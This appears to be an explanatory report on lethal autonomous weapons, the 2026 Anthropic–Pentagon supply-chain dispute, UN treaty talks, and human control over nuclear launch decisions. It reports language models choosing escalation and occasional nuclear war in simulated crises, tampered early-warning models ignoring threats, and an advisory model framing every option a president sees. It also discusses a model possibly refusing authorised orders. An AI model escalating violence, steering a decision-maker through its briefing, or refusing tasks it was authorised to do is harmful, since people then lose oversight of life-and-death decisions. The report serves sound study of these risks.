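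Weapons that target people raise a further problem because a person's legal protection can change within seconds, whereas a type of radar that only armies use is nearly always a military object. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian may carry a rifle to protect livestock. A sensor would have to recognise behaviour and intention, which engineers can specify no more completely than they can specify a pedestrian.

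Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already covers these weapons. It applies to every attack, whatever the technology, and general rules can adapt to weapons that treaty drafters did not foresee. But existing law does not specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long, so commanders have to work that out themselves.

Some opponents of these limits also argue that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group on these weapons, the United States gave examples such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and software that identifies and hits targets more accurately. It also argued that machines could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. Self-destruct mechanisms are a good idea, but they limit a weapon's authority and do not require it to choose its own targets.

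Greater accuracy could save lives, but the total harm also depends on how often armies attack. If crews make 100 attacks and hit the wrong target once in every 50, they make two mistakes. An autonomous weapon that errs once in 200 attacks would average half a mistake over the same 100 attacks, but it would average five if it were so cheap and quick that the army made 1,000 attacks. To show whether autonomous weapons reduce total harm, armies would need to publish records as detailed as those on driverless taxis, including the number of attacks and the harm to civilians.

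### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army may want to set its own limits. In 2026, this led to a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account from a court filing. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026, the department designated the company a supply chain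 risk under two separate laws.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful military tasks its product will perform. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in Anthropic's filing.

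The courts reached different conclusions under the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the other covers "any person". On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law. She also found that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech because the department had wanted to make a public example of the company.

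On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Mondaq notes that they thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

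The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it across the federal government. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

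Anthropic's doubts about reliability are a good reason to keep its models from selecting targets, but the department also has a valid safety concern, because it cannot easily plan around a model that might refuse an order in combat. As with the online shop's agent, a separate gate would enforce a limit more reliably than the model's training, but the military would have to want the limit and maintain it. The June memorandum reduces suppliers' control by barring them from disabling models already in use, according to Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026).

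### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025, a working draft from the convention's group of governmental experts called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, and included limits on targets, duration, area and scale. This moved the talks some way towards the measures the ICRC recommends. In September 2026, the group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

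Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with other campaigners, described these elements as a possible basis for negotiations. It called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

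The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), but the conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

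The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. They are due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately.

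The mandate creates no new restrictions. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another possible forum. A majority there could adopt a treaty over the objections of the United States and Russia, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

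## Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

A nuclear weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never requirement, and its two halves conflict. Every lock that stops a thief from using a weapon is also a part that could jam after a valid order. The designer of the pressure vessel's trip has an easier choice, because an unnecessary trip only loses some production.

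### Locks and two-person control

Many American nuclear weapons contain a permissive action link, a lock that blocks a step needed for detonation until someone enters the right code. Several wrong entries disable the weapon. The United States introduced these locks in the early 1960s, when many of its weapons were at allied bases in Europe with few American guards. The codes come from outside the unit that holds the weapons, so the unit needs outside authorization to use them.

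Two-person control applies to the people who carry out a launch order. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another bunker to do the same.

No such rule applies to the decision to launch. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. The officers who receive the order can check that it is genuine but not whether it is wise, even if bad information has misled the president.

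The US Navy gave more weight to ensuring that its missiles could always be launched when ordered. Until the 1990s, American missile submarines could launch without a code from ashore, because an attack might have killed everyone who could send one. To prevent an unauthorized launch, their crews relied on procedures and on several people acting together.

### Preventing a detonation in an accident

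Codes and crews do little to prevent an accidental detonation when a bomber catches fire or breaks up. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Sandia is the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor there, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

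In the 1970s, Sandia developed a safety design based on three principles:

- Isolation: a barrier around the detonation system keeps out stray electricity, for example from lightning or a damaged cable.
- Incompatibility: the gates in this barrier, called strong links, open only in response to patterns that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. One pattern represents a person's intention to use the weapon, and another depends on the weapon's flight.
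- Inoperability: the detonation system needs certain parts, called weak links, that fail in a fire or crash before the barrier does.

Weak links settle the conflict in favour of "never". A weapon that has been through a serious fire won't work, even if someone later orders its use. The spring brake on a press is designed on the same principle.

The United States set numerical limits in 1968 and has published them.

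| Situation | Highest permitted probability |
| --- | --- |
| Normal storage and operation | One accidental nuclear detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes |
| An accident, such as a fire or crash | One nuclear detonation in a million accidents |
| The weapon's explosive goes off at any single point | One chance in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT |

For a stockpile of 3,700 weapons, the first limit allows a chance of about one in 270,000 that any of them will ever detonate accidentally in normal conditions. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000. Many of the weapons in those accidents, including the two at Goldsboro, were built before the limits were set.

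Engineers would need 3 million realistic accidents to demonstrate the second limit under the test-time formula, so they have to rely on the physics of each part. If two strong links each open wrongly in one accident in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both open wrongly in one accident in a million. A fire hot enough to destroy both strong links would be a common-cause failure, so the weak links have to fail first. The argument works because engineers can analyse and test each part separately.

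### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

These protections do nothing about a valid order that a leader gives because of a false warning.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes.

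On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, the displays at different command posts disagreed, and the satellites and radars detected no missiles. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a cheap chip in a communications device. The device continually sent test messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

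On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Soviet radars could not confirm it for several minutes, until any missiles had risen above the horizon. Petrov reported a malfunction. He later said he had been far from certain, but he did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles and did not trust the new satellites.

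The two American cases are better evidence for independent sensors than for keeping a human in the loop, though people often cite all these cases as proof that a human is necessary. People did the checking, but a simple automatic rule that required satellites and radars to agree would also have rejected both warnings, provided it took its data directly from those sensors. In 1983, the second sensor could not confirm or rule out the warning in time, so a person had to judge it. Even that case is less clear than its fame suggests, because much of it rests on Petrov's own account, he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars.

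A short calculation shows how a second sensor and a person's background knowledge each help. If a sensor never misses an attack, then

P(attack, given a warning) ≈ a / (a + f)

where a is the chance that an attack begins on a given day and f is the chance of a false warning that day. Suppose an attack is likely once in 100 years and the sensor gives one false warning a year. A warning is then real about 1 per cent of the time, and doubting it is sensible. If a second sensor wrongly confirms only one false warning in 1,000, a warning from both is real 91 per cent of the time.

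A person's background knowledge can help them recognise a false warning, but in a crisis it can also make one more convincing. Suppose an officer in such a crisis puts the chance of an attack that day at one in 100. A warning from the first sensor alone then seems almost 80 per cent likely to be real, even though sunlight reflecting off clouds causes false warnings as often as before. Petrov's warning came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, so his scepticism was harder to justify than it would have been in a quiet year.

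None of these four false warnings led to a launch, counting the alarms of 3 and 6 June separately. That record alone shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a launch after such a warning is below about 53 per cent.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leaders in Moscow. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, notably Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it. By his account, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military command, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to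 the surviving missiles.

Popular accounts describe Perimeter as a "dead hand" that would retaliate without anyone's involvement. Yarynich said the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other accounts describe more automation than he did, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty, but how it works today is not public.

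If Yarynich was right, Perimeter delegates authority subject to several interlocks, the last of which is a human decision. The interlocks are not fully independent. An earthquake, for instance, could shake a seismic sensor and cut communication cables, which is a reason to check for the light and radiation of an explosion as well.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made an early launch less tempting, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow can wait to see whether a warning is real. This is a serious argument, but it applies to any force that can survive an attack, whether or not its response is automatic.

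### Arguments for automated retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an automated system using AI, with the responses decided in advance. They wrote that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order.

Another argument for automating retaliation is that it makes the threat more credible. After a devastating attack, retaliation no longer saves anyone at home, so an enemy might bet that the surviving leaders would not order it. An automatic system would retaliate without their order. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Those experiments measured people's reactions to imagined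 threats, and a government in a real crisis might respond differently.

The same loss of control makes a mistaken launch harder to stop. Let a be the yearly chance of a surprise attack without automation, b the chance with it, and q the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake. Automation reduces the total risk only if

a − b > q

Suppose, for illustration, that a is one in 1,000 and automation halves it. The system must then launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years, and it would take about 6,000 years of testing to show that it does. The American warning system showed attacks that were not happening three times in seven months, once in November 1979 and twice in June 1980. An automatic system that acted on those displays would have failed the requirement by a wide margin.

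Countries can also make a quick decision unnecessary. Missile submarines at sea are hard to find, so they can retaliate days after an attack. Each British prime minister writes a letter of instructions to the commander of every missile submarine, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. A person still carries out those instructions. Supporters of automation can object that better sensors may one day expose submarines, or that an attack might cut off their communications. Even then, protected command posts and several successors with launch authority would address the problem without letting software start a nuclear war.

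### Three roles for AI

Few governments openly propose giving a learned component the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They are much more likely to use AI for advice or early warning, where it can still influence the decision to launch.

| Role | What the AI does | How an error could lead to a launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch authority | Sends the order itself | The error launches the weapons directly |
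| Advice | Assesses the enemy's intentions, or drafts and ranks responses | A leader chooses from misleading options |
| Early warning | Detects missiles in satellite and radar data | A leader responds to an attack that is not happening |

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains why nuclear command is a poor setting for learned components. Training data are scarce, so a model that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. An enemy could tamper with the data to make the model ignore particular threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis. Early-warning models have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from, so developers have to simulate attacks.

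A person can formally make the launch decision while a model shapes everything that person sees. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide. A model combines all the sensor data and puts the probability of an attack at 97 per cent. It estimates that waiting will mean losing two-thirds of the country's land-based missiles, and it lists three responses, all nuclear. The president picks one. A human made the decision, as the rules require, but the model supplied the probability, the deadline and the choices. If the model had misclassified sunlight as missiles, the president could not have detected the error from its output.

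The president is then as exposed to automation bias as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. RSIS adds that a model's recommendations can seem more objective than human assessments.

In 1979, officers could ask radar crews what they had detected. To preserve that check, data from at least two kinds of sensor should reach the decision-maker without passing through the model. The briefing should also include the evidence against an attack and the option to wait.

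AI could also make some mistakes less likely. A model might learn to recognise reflections from clouds, or give analysts more time by sorting data faster. The model would be safest as an extra check that can cast doubt on a warning but cannot confirm one by itself. It could wrongly cast doubt on a real warning, so the original warning should still reach the people on duty.

### Language models in simulated crises

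Researchers have tested how language models behave when they act as national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of eight fictional countries with each of five models, including GPT-4. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

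Payne's own study used more recent models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, three of which matched a model against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, without numerical severity scores. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

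Over 329 turns, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and Payne found that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not hold the models back.

The results were very different when games had deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. The sample is small, and the scenarios differed in other ways too. Still, the result is directly relevant to nuclear advice, because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. A model that seemed cautious in unhurried tests might recommend something very different when an attack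 appeared to be minutes away.

The study does not show how often a model would recommend nuclear war to a real government. The models played leaders rather than advisers, and no people played the same games for comparison. Every game produced a winner, so the rules may partly explain why the models refused to back down. Simulated accidents caused some of the escalation. Developers have since released newer models, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control. The results do not provide a failure probability for a safety case, but they are a good reason to test any advisory model under time pressure and with differently worded versions of the same crisis.

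### What governments have promised

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They restated the commitment in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of these weapons.

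China and the United States made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi met. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes them as affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Under the American-Chinese wording, the president with six minutes to decide kept control, because a person made the decision. The three-country wording also covers actions "critical" to informing the decision, so it should apply to the model that prepared the briefing. However, it does not define "critical" or "involvement", and an officer who glances at the model's output before passing it on might count as involved. Russia is not a party to either statement.

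In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This statement of policy carries no penalty, and it is clearer about how a decision is carried out than about the information used to make it. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

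### The UN resolution and its opponents

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

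The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. An earlier committee vote was almost the same, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

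France, Britain and the United States said they voted no because the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They repeated their commitment to human control in the same statement, so they were not rejecting that principle. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risks. According to RSIS, Russia objected that it was too early for the General Assembly to discuss the issue and that the discussion should begin among the nuclear-weapon states. RSIS also suggests that these states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. This is an inference, but it would explain why the three countries opposed a demand so close to their own promise. The resolution covers whole command systems and asks for published policies, while the promise lets each government decide which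 actions are critical.

Several less hostile governments also criticised the text. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have addressed the specific difficulties of human control over nuclear weapons and how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also objected that the text mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to seek agreement and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway.

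The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether that session adopted a follow-up resolution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

India, which had abstained in 2025, addressed the issue in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026. Its representative, Manish Tewari, said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", News India Times (2026) reports. Like the American-Chinese statement, the principle covers the decision but not the information a leader bases it on.

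On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration mentions early warning as well as command, control and communications, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference.
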